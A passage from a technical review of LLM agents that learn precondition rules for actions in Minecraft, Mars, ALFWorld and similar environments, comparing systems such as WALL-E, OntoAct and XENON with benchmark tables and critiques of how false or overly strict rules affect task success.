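Another rule forbids crafting a second wooden pickaxe, which the game allows but is wasteful. The critic can find such waste because it reads whole trajectories, where repeated actions are easy to see. Temporal logic can express "eventually" and "until", but Gokhale and colleagues' rules only link the current state to the next action, so a rule can depend on earlier events only if the state records them. For Minecraft, the researchers wrote the list of 30 yes-or-no facts about the state and 20 actions by hand.

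Many of the rules prescribe actions as well as checking them. Of the 20 rules the critic wrote for one Minecraft agent, eight forbid an action and 12 prescribe one. One of the 12 requires an agent with logs but no planks to craft planks. Together, the 12 form a partial script for obtaining a diamond, so the agent's efficiency gains may come from following the script as much as from avoiding errors.

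Prescriptive rules can also conflict in a way that failure rules cannot. One rule requires an agent to craft a stone pickaxe if it is near a crafting table, has three cobblestones and two sticks, and has no stone pickaxe. Another requires it to craft a furnace if it is near the table, has eight cobblestones, and there is no furnace. An agent near the table with eight cobblestones, two sticks and neither item has to craft both at once, so the rules allow no single action. The system then falls back to a minimal set of hand-written rules, and the critic later tries to repair the conflict. This agent had no hand-written rules, so it would presumably act without any rules.

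LogicGuard also handles repeated rejections differently, deleting a rule if the actor breaks it more than a set number of times. This frees the agent from false rules, but correct rules about common mistakes are also likely to reach the threshold and be deleted.

Gokhale and colleagues argue that a trajectory of N steps can produce at most N rules if every state must still allow some action. This bound doesn't hold for the kind of rules they use, because their proof assumes one condition for each state in the trajectory, and many conditions can be true of the same state. For example, if the agent had a log and stood near a table at a single step, the critic could write two rules from that step, one about each condition.

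In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the researchers attribute the remaining failures to errors in the agent's pathfinding software. Each version made only five attempts, so 4.5% is about eight actions. On Behavior, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the agent completed 72 of 100 tasks with LogicGuard and 47 without it. However, the critic worked for up to two rounds on the tasks that the agent had failed. The 72 completed tasks therefore seem to include some that the agent retried with rules learned from those same tasks, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

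### Choosing a check to suit the task

The systems so far apply one kind of check to every task. In *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*, Gürsun (2026) added a *task profiler*, an LLM that reads a description of the environment and chooses how the agent should learn rules and produce valid actions. For a task with few constraints, checking the model's proposed actions may be enough. If constraints build up over time, the profiler can choose to have code list every valid action.

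Gürsun tested this on two games. In Guess My Number, the agent has 15 turns to find a number between 0 and 10,000, using hints about its distance that become more accurate each turn. The profiler selected rule learning from single steps of successful games and a "hybrid guided" method for producing guesses. In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, and each guess reveals which letters are right. For this game, the profiler selected rule learning from whole games, including failed ones, and the use of code to list the valid words.

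If the LLM's guess is invalid, the code chooses a replacement instead of asking the LLM to guess again. It removes every word that contradicts the clues so far and picks either the first remaining word or a random one. The agent therefore always has a valid action as long as the list contains one. This requires a manageable list of candidates and a reliable test of validity, which the environment supplied in these games.

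In the Wordle tests, the system corrected an average of over 60% of invalid guesses in the same turn, although code that lists the valid words should correct all of them. The rate may be lower because Gürsun switched on the code only after the first 10 of 30 rounds. If the average covers every round, correcting every invalid guess in the last 20 would give about 67%. The experiments also don't show how much the profiler's choices helped, because they don't include an agent given the wrong strategy for its game.

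The Wordle check is also stricter than the standard game, which accepts guesses that contradict earlier clues. Such guesses can be useful. If a player knows the word ends in "-ight", it could be "fight", "light", "might" or "sight", among others. Guessing "films" cannot win, but it tests all four first letters at once. The check would reject it, so the player might have to try the words one at a time.

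## How much learned rules improve prediction and task success

The most direct measure of learned rules is how many of the world model's wrong predictions they correct. For the first WALL-E, Zhou and colleagues took transitions from the Minecraft test tasks, had the LLM predict each outcome without any rules, and collected the ones it got wrong. The *cover rate* is the share of these that the rules put right:

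cover rate = mispredictions corrected by the rules / all mispredictions.

The final rules corrected 87% of the mispredictions for crafting, 96% for mining, 100% for gathering and 91% for fighting. Gathering and fighting reached these levels after the first three training tasks, while crafting and mining needed more. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, so the rules carried over to new tasks. In Mars, the cover rate of WALL-E 2.0 rose from 0 to 92.3% over five learning episodes.

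The cover rate doesn't count correct predictions that the rules make wrong. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 700 succeed and 300 fail, and the LLM predicts every outcome correctly except 200 of the failures. Its accuracy is 80%. Rules that catch 180 of those 200 failures have a cover rate of 90%, and they raise accuracy to 98% if they block nothing else. If they also block 140 of the actions that would have succeeded, accuracy is 84%, but the cover rate is still 90%. A rule that rejected every action would have a cover rate of 100% and an accuracy of 30%.

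The perfect result on gathering comes from a rule that gathering fails in low light, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gathering at night sometimes succeeds. The rule would also block attempts that would have succeeded, and this would not affect the cover rate.

Accuracy over all predictions counts both kinds of change. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) reports it for two small world models, with one billion and four billion parameters, averaged over three text environments. With the first WALL-E's method, accuracy was 60.2% for the smaller model and 66.3% for the larger. A second version, which ran learned rules as programs and gave the model their output as text, reached only 49.0% and 56.5%. A third version combined the programs' scores directly with the model's own and reached 82.7% and 83.7%. The last two versions ran the same programs, so the value of a rule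 depends heavily on how the system uses it. The second version only loosely imitates WALL-E 2.0, in which the code can override the prediction. Small models may also follow long prompts less well than the GPT-4 models that WALL-E used.

### Minecraft

Better predictions are useful only if the agent completes more tasks. Zhou and colleagues used 30 Minecraft tasks for training and 24 for testing, with GPT-4o as WALL-E's language model. Each game began in a random place with an empty inventory and hostile creatures around, and the attempt failed if the agent died.

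| Agent | Success rate | Replanning rounds | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-E | 69% | 15.77 | 60,349 |
| Ghost in the Minecraft (GITM) | 54% | 25.49 | 74,639 |
| DEPS | 37% | 35.36 | 93,561 |

GITM is the fairest comparison because it also learns from experience, whereas DEPS learns nothing from earlier tasks.

WALL-E outperformed GITM only on the harder tasks. On wood and stone items, both agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. WALL-E led by 6 points on iron, 16 on diamond, 26 on redstone and 40 on gold, so the four gold tasks account for nearly half of the overall difference. Oddly, WALL-E succeeded more often on gold tasks (69%) than on iron ones (63%), even though an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine gold. This may be due to the particular tools and armour in the test, or to chance, which can't be ruled out because the results include no measure of spread.

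The other two columns, replanning rounds and tokens, are weaker evidence than they look because Zhou and colleagues recorded the maximum for both whenever a task failed. An agent that fails more often therefore scores worse on all three measures, even if it is no less efficient on the tasks it completes.

WALL-E's 69% is higher than the 59% that Zhou and colleagues quote for human players from another study, though people did better on iron (86%). The best vision-based agent in the comparison reached only 47%, but these agents had to work from images, while WALL-E received a structured list of its inventory and surroundings. The agents all used models from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model may need fewer corrections from learned rules.

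### Worlds with unfamiliar rules

In Mars, Tang and colleagues altered the terrain, the conditions of survival (such as whether cows attack), and the task dependencies (which tools and materials each task requires), separately and in combination. Their rule-learning method, Induction from Reflection (IfR), gives the LLM the rules it learns in natural language, along with a library of successful plans.

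The table gives the average reward in each world. DreamerV3 uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns by trial and error, and has no language model. It stores what it learns in neural network weights, so its policy is opaque.

| What is altered | WALL-E 2.0 | IfR | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 13.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 6.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
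| Terrain and survival | 5.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 3.2 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 6.7 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

IfR did better than WALL-E 2.0 in all three worlds with exactly two alterations, although each difference is small enough to be chance. WALL-E 2.0 has the higher average overall, but almost three-quarters of its lead comes from the survival world. Without that world, the averages are 5.5 for WALL-E 2.0 and 5.1 for IfR, a difference that chance could easily explain with nine attempts per world.

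Learned preconditions should matter most in the four worlds with altered task dependencies, where the agent must learn which tool or material an action now requires. There, WALL-E 2.0 averaged 4.2, IfR 4.0 and DreamerV3 7.5. About nine-tenths of WALL-E 2.0's lead over IfR comes from worlds where the usual tools and recipes still work.

The benchmark's second measure is more favourable to WALL-E 2.0. It is

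score = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of attempts in which the agent unlocked achievement i, and there are 22 achievements. Because of the logarithm, going from 0 to 10% on one achievement adds about 13 times as much to the sum as going from 50 to 60%. Over the seven altered worlds, WALL-E 2.0 scored about 15% and IfR about 7%. Without the survival world the scores are about 9% and 6%, so WALL-E 2.0 seems to have unlocked more of the achievements that agents rarely reach.

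Zhou and colleagues attribute WALL-E 2.0's advantage over IfR partly to running rules as code, but their own results make this doubtful. WALL-E 2.0 also has a knowledge graph and a scene graph. With code rules but no graphs, its reward was 5.1, slightly below IfR's. (The figures for this version are identical to those for the first WALL-E, so it may be the same agent.) With the graphs alone, the reward was 4.4. IfR also differs in design, with separate components for choosing tasks, planning and acting. The IfR figures are copied from Tang and colleagues, who ran a January 2024 version of GPT-4, while the WALL-E 2.0 paper names its model only as GPT-4.

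### Experience against final performance

DreamerV3 had the highest average, but Tang and colleagues trained a separate copy of it for each world for one million steps, whereas WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600. PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, averaged a reward of 0.0 with the same million steps, so a large amount of experience is not enough by itself.

The ratio of about 180 to 1 overstates how much faster the rules make learning. WALL-E 2.0 started with what its LLM had learned from text, and it received the names and positions of objects instead of an image. One of its commands, such as exploring in one direction for several steps, can also cover many of the game's basic moves. If the 5,600 steps are commands, the difference in experience is smaller than 180 to 1.

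WALL-E 2.0 is still more useful than DreamerV3 for an agent that has to cope with a new environment within a few attempts. If a simulator can easily supply a million steps, these results favour DreamerV3, particularly when several rules have changed at once. In the world with all three alterations, WALL-E 2.0 unlocked just over one achievement per attempt, compared with about five for DreamerV3.

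### The effect of the verifiers alone

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that precondition checks raise task success. Besides the verifiers, their agent uses guidance on the stages of a task, which an LLM derives from past successes. They compared it with seven other agents, all using the same version of GPT-4o. The simplest was ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions and learns nothing between tasks.

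| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and stage guidance | 94.78% | 51% | 94% |
| Best of the other agents | 88.81% | 35% | 88% |
| WALL-E 2.0 | 82.84% | 34% | 66% |
| ReAct | 76.87% | 32% | 62% |

Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable routines as text, came second on ALFWorld. Reflexion came second on WebShop, and ExpeL on TextCraft.

These totals combine the effects of both parts. Wen and colleagues measured each effect separately only on ALFWorld, where they ran all 134 test tasks with each part removed in turn.

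| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 103 | 76.87% | 22.57 |
| Verifiers only | 121 | 90.30% | 20.30 |
| Stage guidance only | 115 | 85.82% | 20.49 |
| Both | 127 | 94.78% | 14.60 |

The agent completed 18 more tasks with verifiers alone than with neither verifiers nor stage guidance, and 12 more with both than with guidance alone. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Guidance added fewer completed tasks (12 alone and 6 on top of the verifiers), but when the agent had both, guidance did more than the verifiers to shorten successful attempts.

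The gain from verifiers is surprisingly large given how few errors they prevented. Invalid actions fell from about 3.8 per task to 2.6, and each uses only one of the agent's 50 steps. The gain is probably this large because invalid actions are concentrated in a few tasks where the agent gets stuck and keeps repeating a refused command. The verifiers prevented about 150 invalid actions over the whole test. If most of them were in the 18 additional tasks, the verifiers saved eight or nine steps in each, and the agent may also have learned from the explanations.

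Part of the gain may also come from extra thinking, because each revision is another call to the LLM. An agent made to reconsider some of its actions without any rule might also improve, but the ablation does not include such an agent.

It is unclear how much the verifiers contributed on WebShop and TextCraft. The two WebShop rules could save the agent some of its 15 steps but can't help it recognise the right product, so the stage guidance may well account for most of the rise from 32% to 51%. The verifiers could plausibly have contributed more on TextCraft, because the rules there check recipes and ingredients, which are the main difficulty of the game.

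### Why WALL-E 2.0 has such different scores

WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of the ALFWorld tests in its own paper, by Zhou and colleagues, but only 82.84% (111 of 134) in the comparison by Wen and colleagues. A weaker model does not explain the drop, because Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is newer and generally stronger than the GPT-3.5-Instruct that Zhou and colleagues used. The tests also seem about equally hard, since ReAct scored 74% in one paper and 76.87% in the other.

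The studies differ in how the agent learned. Zhou and colleagues alternated learning with testing and reached 98% after four rounds. Wen and colleagues gave every method that learns from experience the same 50 training tasks, collected in advance. WALL-E 2.0 is designed to update its rules as it acts, so it may learn less well from a fixed record. If the 98% is also the highest of several test results, choosing the highest will have raised the figure slightly.

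Another difference is what counts as a failure. One of WALL-E 2.0's published ALFWorld rules blocks the agent from going to a place it has already searched if the object it wants isn't there. The code then suggests where the object was last seen, or lists the places still unexplored. This is good search advice, but it isn't a precondition, because the game allows the move. For all the agents they compared, Wen and colleagues counted an action as a failure only if the game refused it. By that definition, the search rule would correct no failures, so WALL-E 2.0's pruning would drop it.

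Losing that rule can explain only a small part of the 15-point gap, because Zhou and colleagues measured 95% in their own ablation with action rules and no graphs. The rest must come from something else, perhaps the agent's basic prompt, the conversion of text into state fields or the limit of 50 steps.

Adapting WALL-E to a new test involves many such choices. *CASSANDRA* (2026), a project on world models for environments with random outcomes, rewrote all of WALL-E's prompts to fit its own states and actions. It retrieved five similar past transitions for each prediction, and collected the record with an agent that acted at random and chose an invalid action a fifth of the time. These choices are reasonable, but a low score for the adapted version could reflect the adaptation as much as the method.

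### Tests with newer models

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ALFWorld test with GPT-5.6 Luna, and its version of WALL-E completed 129 of 134 tasks (96.3%). This is close to the original 98%, but it doesn't show that the rules were responsible, because the ALFWorld comparison didn't include a version of the agent without them.

A strong model may hardly need the rules in ALFWorld. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, added WALL-E's checks to agents using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ALFWorld, the checks improved a ReAct agent using Llama. Sonnet already completed nearly all the tasks without the checks, both there and in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments.

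Sonnet had more room to improve in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, but the checks made little difference there either. Kumar and colleagues think this is because Sonnet rarely attempts invalid actions. Sonnet improved substantially when it could query a separate component about where an object might be.

Only the ALFWorld checks came from WALL-E. Kumar and colleagues wrote their own checks for BabyAI, and for ScienceWorld they used the game itself to determine whether each action was valid. No learned rule could be more accurate than the ScienceWorld checks, yet they did not help one of the Qwen agents. The benefit for weaker models may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers ended any attempt after ten invalid actions in a row, and a check can prevent such a streak.

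In one of Sonnet's failures, the task was to heat an egg and put it in the bin. The egg was already in the bin, but the agent used up its steps searching the fridge, the cupboards and the drawers. The checks could not prevent this because all of those moves were valid.

These results suggest that rules help where the model's existing beliefs are wrong. *EvoBelief* (2026) supports this for ALFWorld. Its agent keeps a rule only after validating it, and the improvement was concentrated in tasks that involve cooling an object, heating one or placing two. In those tasks, the model had wrong beliefs about what an action does or about the order of two steps.

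Mars alters its worlds so that a model's existing beliefs about them are wrong, so even a stronger model should have something to learn. Lee and colleagues ran several agents in the seven altered worlds with GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without reasoning before each answer, and with another GPT-5.6 model, Terra. They also tested their own agent, OntoAct. People first define the types of object and relation that matter in an environment. An LLM then uses these types to write conditions from recorded experience, and software checks each proposed action against them. A condition can be true, false or unknown, and missing information alone never blocks an action. The table gives the average Mars score.

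| Agent | Luna | Luna with reasoning | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without learned rules | 8.0% | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| WALL-E | 6.5% | 9.9% | 7.8% |
| IfR | 9.6% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| OntoAct | 15.9% | 23.0% | 21.6% |

Better models raised every agent's score, but OntoAct and IfR still outperformed ReAct. OntoAct's lead was about 8 to 10 points with all three models, and IfR's lead was larger with the two stronger ones. Learned rules can therefore still help a 2026 model in an unfamiliar world.

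WALL-E did not benefit in the same way. It scored below ReAct with every model and fell further behind as the models improved. Its average reward with Luna was 4.4, compared with 5.3 for ReAct, 5.8 for IfR and 7.8 for OntoAct, which reversed the original order of WALL-E 2.0 and IfR. Chance could explain WALL-E's lower reward, since there were only five attempts per world. It is a less likely explanation for the lower scores, which appeared with all three models. But this version of WALL-E learned from a shared set of exploration records, which may again have put it at a disadvantage.

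NeSyC, another agent that checks actions against learned logical rules, did much worse, with an average reward of 0.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to overly strict conditions that blocked its plans and left it waiting.

The most relevant Mars result is from the world where only the task dependencies changed. OntoAct earned a reward of 11.3 there, compared with 7.3 for IfR, 4.1 for ReAct and 3.9 for WALL-E. But when survival and task dependencies both changed, OntoAct earned less than ReAct (5.5 compared with 6.5), and with all three kinds of change, no agent averaged more than 1.5.

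Lee and colleagues also examined how often the agents violated resource requirements that both OntoAct and IfR had already learned correctly. With Luna, 70 of OntoAct's 245 first proposals violated one of these requirements, and its checks stopped all 70. IfR had the same requirements in its prompt but still executed 20 violating commands out of 107. The two agents were in different situations, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fairly recent model evidently keeps proposing actions that contradict a correct rule, at least when it does not reason first.

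Precondition rules were less useful in a test where most mistakes are feasible actions. Lee and colleagues built factories in the game Factorio, each with a hidden fault, and gave the agents old maintenance records. An agent can replace almost any machine, but only the right repair fixes the fault. In medium-sized factories, WALL-E repaired 36% of the faults, ReAct 53%, IfR 67% and OntoAct 83%. WALL-E also repaired fewer faults than ReAct in small and large factories. IfR and OntoAct can use rules about how the factory works to find the cause of a fault, rather than only to check whether a repair is possible.

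No published test of learned precondition rules appears to use the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which are stronger than GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The results with Terra give some indication of what to expect. With Terra, OntoAct found the right repair in all 36 medium-sized factories and needed fewer than half as many turns as with Luna. The agents without OntoAct's checks also succeeded more often with Terra than with Luna, but they still averaged at least about eight unsuccessful repairs per factory, compared with 0.4 for OntoAct.

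## When a learned rule is wrong

In Mars, overly strict conditions left the agent NeSyC waiting instead of acting. One of WALL-E's six Minecraft rules could have the same effect. Under this rule, gathering fails whenever the sky light level is below 1.0, and the blocked agent is advised to wait until the level is higher. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gathering at night sometimes succeeds. They explain that hostile creatures often make it fail, and that their method can't handle such chance outcomes and typically treats them as failures.

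### Darkness and creatures

In Minecraft, hostile creatures appear in the dark and attack the agent while it picks a flower, which can make it fail. The darkness itself doesn't prevent the picking. WALL-E's recorded state includes the darkness but not the creatures, so the LLM wrote its rule about light.

Low light is a reasonable stand-in for danger as long as the two occur together. When they don't, the rule can wrongly block gathering on a quiet night or wrongly allow it by day next to a creature that has survived the sunrise. The rule also doesn't account for anything that protects the agent without changing the light. It would still make the agent wait in the sample state that Zhou and colleagues print, where the light level is 0.2 but the agent is in full health and wears a complete set of diamond armour.

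The light threshold of 1.0 is probably stricter than it needed to be to fit the evidence. WALL-E's agent can change the time of day with a command whose three settings give light levels of 1.0 (morning), 0.25 (night) and 0.2 (midnight). If most recorded attempts were at these levels, a threshold of 0.3 would fit the record just as well. The stricter rule also blocks gathering at dusk, and probably in rain, which dims the sky in Minecraft.

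The same command limits the harm from a false rejection, because a blocked agent can switch to morning and gather then, which may take only one extra action. Without the command, the agent would have to wait through a night of about seven minutes, and WALL-E's tasks have a ten-minute limit.

### Passing the test by luck

WALL-E discards any rule that blocks even one recorded success. Suppose gathering at night succeeds 20% of the time. The light rule is then false, but it passes the test if every recorded night attempt failed. For five independent attempts, the probability of this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The table gives the probability for other cases.

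| Night attempts in the record | True success rate 5% | True success rate 20% | True success rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |

In the other 67% of cases with five attempts, at least one attempt succeeds and the software deletes the rule. The agent then gets no warning about an action that fails four times out of five. Keeping the rule and deleting it are both wrong because the rule format cannot express "usually fails".

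The success rate also depends on how much the agent tries to gather with a single command, which the light rule doesn't take into account. If the agent has an 85% chance of collecting each log without a fatal interruption, a command to collect one log succeeds 85% of the time, but a command to collect ten succeeds only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

### The evidence that a ban prevents

More data would normally expose a rule that passed by luck. But the light rule stops the agent from gathering at night, so the agent never records a success that could contradict it. The later record seems to support the rule, because the agent now gathers by day and mostly succeeds. A missing rule is easier to correct because the agent keeps failing and each failure goes into the record.

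The 33% figure is for an agent that makes five night attempts before the rule takes effect. If a system adds the rule after the first failure, the first night attempt has an 80% chance of leading to a lasting ban. WALL-E updated its rules after every three training tasks, and its gathering rules reached their final cover rate after the first three tasks. The light rule may therefore rest on very few nights. WALL-E 2.0 updates its rules after every step, which leaves even less time for contrary evidence.

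WALL-E 2.0 can still get some evidence about whether a rule is wrong, because it executes a rejected action once it runs out of revisions. But this mostly tests rules that leave the agent with no alternative. For example, an agent that can wait for morning will rarely reach the revision limit.

### Gaps in the record

A correct rule can give the wrong result if the state it is checked against is incomplete or out of date. In Mars, the agent sees only 7 by 9 squares of a 64 by 64 grid, or about 1.5%. WALL-E 2.0's scene graph helps by storing what the agent has seen elsewhere, but creatures move, and in some Mars worlds mining a tree leaves coal in its place. If a check relies on outdated information in the graph and the action fails, the system may wrongly attribute the failure to the rule.

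Revising a rule when the error is actually in the description of the situation can slow learning. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the preconditions and effects of actions in visual environments, some only partly visible. When an action fails, an LLM first checks whether the description of the situation was wrong, for example because an object was missing from it. If so, the system corrects the description and leaves the preconditions alone. Without this check, the number of actions needed for learning rose from 158 to 287 in ALFRED, a simulated household, and from 135 to 928 in RTFM, a game in which the player must read instructions to defeat enemies.

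Further exploration doesn't help if the state has no field for the relevant feature. Suppose gathering fails exactly when a creature is nearby, which happens on 80% of nights. In a system that records only light, night gathering would appear to succeed at random 20% of the time. With a field for nearby creatures, the outcome would be fully predictable and an absolute rule would be correct. A mixture of successes and failures under the same recorded conditions is therefore a reason to look for a missing field before estimating the odds.

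Too few examples lead to missing rules as well as false ones. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the rules that their agent, IfR, had learned in Mars with the true rules of each world. After five learning episodes, the agent had found only about 28% of the true rules. Rules about terrain were the easiest to learn, and rules about required tools and materials were the hardest, probably because there are more possibilities. Tang and colleagues think five episodes may not have given the agent enough time to explore.

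### Worlds that change

Learning also becomes harder when several familiar rules are wrong at once. The table shows the average Mars reward by how many of the three aspects of the game (terrain, survival and task dependencies) differ from the standard version.

| Aspects changed | WALL-E 2.0 | IfR | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Two | 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Three | 1.3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

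WALL-E 2.0 loses more than half its reward when a second aspect of the world changes, and most of what remains when a third does. DreamerV3, which learns from far more experience and writes no rules, declines much less, so the combined worlds seem especially hard for the rule-learning agents. But only one world has all three changes, and it may be unusually difficult.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that their rules fit specific mechanics and can't capture more complex ones. Another likely reason is that each failure has more possible causes. If the required tool has changed, stone looks like something else and cows shoot arrows, an agent that fails once at mining has little chance of working out why. An agent that dies early also collects less evidence.

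Giving an agent correct rules only partly solves the problem. Tang and colleagues gave a ReAct agent the true rules of the world in which survival and task dependencies had both changed, and its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. In the standard game, the agent earned 7.9 when given that game's true rules. The LLM evidently had trouble applying rules that contradicted what it already knew.

An environment can also change after the agent has learned its rules, for instance through a software update. Suppose making a table used to take one piece of wood and now takes four. The old successes with one piece contradict the correct new rule, so WALL-E's test would discard that rule while those successes remain in the record. If the requirement falls from four to one, the old rule keeps blocking attempts with fewer than four pieces, so the agent doesn't find out that they would now succeed. Learning only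 from recent transitions, as WALL-E 2.0 does, should help in the first case but not the second.

### Success rates instead of absolute rules

When an action's outcome depends partly on chance, the simplest remedy is to store how often the action succeeds under a given condition. A common estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five failed nights, the estimated success rate is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%, and later successes can raise it.

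The agent can then weigh the odds against the stakes. Let p be the chance of success, W the value of not having to wait until morning, and L the loss from a failed attempt. Gathering at night is worthwhile if

pW > (1 − p)L.

With p at 20%, gathering at once is worthwhile only if W is more than four times L. Waiting may therefore be the right choice for most agents, even though the absolute rule is false. An agent in diamond armour has a smaller L and probably a higher p, so it may do better to gather at once.

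Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built probabilities into the rules themselves. In their system, OneLife, an LLM writes "laws" in the form of short programs. Each law has a precondition and a probability distribution over what happens when that precondition is true. One law might give the probabilities of a zombie's next position, for example. If several laws apply to the same feature of the next state, the system combines them:

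p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here v is a possible value of the feature, φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i assigns to it, and θᵢ is that law's weight. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. A false law ends up with a weight near zero, so it has almost no effect on the prediction.

Suppose one law gives gathering at night a 5% chance of success, and another gives an armed agent a 90% chance. If both have a weight of 1, the score for success is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and the score for failure is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, so the predicted chance of success is 32%. If armed agents keep succeeding at night, the weight of the first law falls. At a weight of 0.5 the prediction is 67%, and at zero it is 90%.

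After OneLife had learned from a single episode, Khan and colleagues tested it in a version of Crafter, the game on which Mars is based. For each test transition, the model had to rank the true next state against 6 to 10 impossible ones, such as one in which the agent had crafted an item without the prerequisites. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the true state's rank, so a perfect model scores 1. PoE-World is an earlier method that also combines weighted programs, and WorldCoder writes a single program that assumes no randomness.

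| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| OneLife's laws without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |

WorldCoder did worse than random guessing, probably because random events make almost any single exact prediction wrong. Learned weights clearly helped OneLife, but it still ranked the true state first less than one time in five, which is far too unreliable for blocking an agent's actions. It compared plans more successfully, choosing the better of two in all three scenarios, though random guessing would also do this one time in eight. The test gave the model the complete game state, so it doesn't show how well the method works when some features are unrecorded.

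*CASSANDRA* keeps preconditions absolute and models chance separately. Code determines whether an action is valid and what its fixed effects are, while a network of probability distributions predicts random quantities such as the number of customers. With this split, gathering at night is a valid action with an uncertain result, so it needs no precondition about light.

In a game about running a theme park, CASSANDRA's agent avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs, compared with 27% for an adapted WALL-E that used the same planning method. A version of CASSANDRA that had the same code but predicted each random quantity independently survived in only 29% of runs, so the gain came mainly from modelling how these quantities affect one another. More accurate preconditions are unlikely to explain it, because the planner left out invalid actions from the start.

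### Trying blocked actions

A success rate stays accurate only if the agent keeps attempting the action, so one solution is to execute a blocked action occasionally. If night gathering succeeds 20% of the time, the first success takes an average of five trials, and 14 trials give a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent that overrides the rule one time in ten would need an average of about 50 blocked proposals to get the first success and about 140 to complete 14 trials.

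If the rule is correct, all these trials fail, so they make sense only where failure does little harm. In ALFWorld, a failed action wastes one step. At night in Minecraft, it can kill the agent and end the task. The agent could reduce the risk by wearing armour and gathering only one log during a training run. If it also recorded whether any creatures were nearby, the trials could show that light was not the direct cause.

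Records from an agent that doesn't follow the rules can also provide evidence that a rule is wrong. CASSANDRA learned from games played by a separate planner with access to the real simulator, so those games could include successful actions that CASSANDRA's own preconditions would have blocked.

### Correcting the LLM's beliefs from experience

In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made retrying part of the agent's normal routine. Their agent, XENON, has to learn which items it needs to obtain others, and whether to mine, craft or smelt each one. For example, an iron nugget requires an iron ingot, which the agent can get only by smelting. After each attempt, it learns only whether it succeeded.

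XENON starts with requirements predicted by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small LLM, and with human-written plans for three items. The predictions contain many errors, including items that don't exist in the game. XENON corrects them with a fixed procedure and doesn't ask the LLM to reconsider. Whenever the agent obtains an item, XENON replaces that item's predicted requirements with what the agent used.

A failure is harder to interpret, because either the command or the list of requirements could be wrong. For each item, XENON counts the successes (S) and failures (F) of each command, and stops using a command when

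F ≥ S + 2.

XENON rules out a new command after it fails twice in a row. Once it has ruled out all three commands for an item, it concludes that the item's requirements are wrong. It replaces them with the requirements of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and increases the required quantities with each revision. It also clears the item's counts so the agent can try every command again.

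After revising an item's requirements more than three times, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the requirements of other items. In case the item is real but hard to get, XENON also sets the item's own requirements to eight of every resource the agent has used in crafting.

Clearing the counts prevents a permanent ban, since a rejected command gets another chance once the alternatives have failed. The margin of two also allows for some bad luck. If a correct command works 90% of the time, the probability that failures ever get two ahead of successes is (0.1/0.9)², or 1.2%. That probability rises to 18% for a command that works 70% of the time, and to 100% for one that works half the time or less. XENON would therefore still rule out an action that succeeds 20% of the time. It also wouldn't learn that night is the problem, because its counts don't distinguish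 between day and night.

Lee and colleagues compared XENON with two other agents. One asks the LLM to correct its own predictions about what each item requires, using its previous answers and a record of what happened. The other, an earlier agent called DECKARD, never revises those predictions for items it repeatedly fails to obtain. The measure was the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent had exactly right after 400 episodes. XENON reached about 60% in MineRL, where a neural network controls the character and often fails, and about 90% in Mineflayer, where more reliable hand-written code controls it. The self-correcting agent did no better than DECKARD, and both levelled off at about 40% in each environment.

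The researchers then used a text version of the game in which the agent carries out every command perfectly. They changed the required materials, the correct commands or both, and replaced parts of XENON with LLM self-correction or no correction. The table gives the share of items with the right requirements.

| Correction of requirements | Correction of commands | Standard game | Altered requirements | Altered commands | Both altered |
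|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| XENON | LLM | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| XENON | None | 84% | 84% | 12% | 12% |
| LLM | XENON | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
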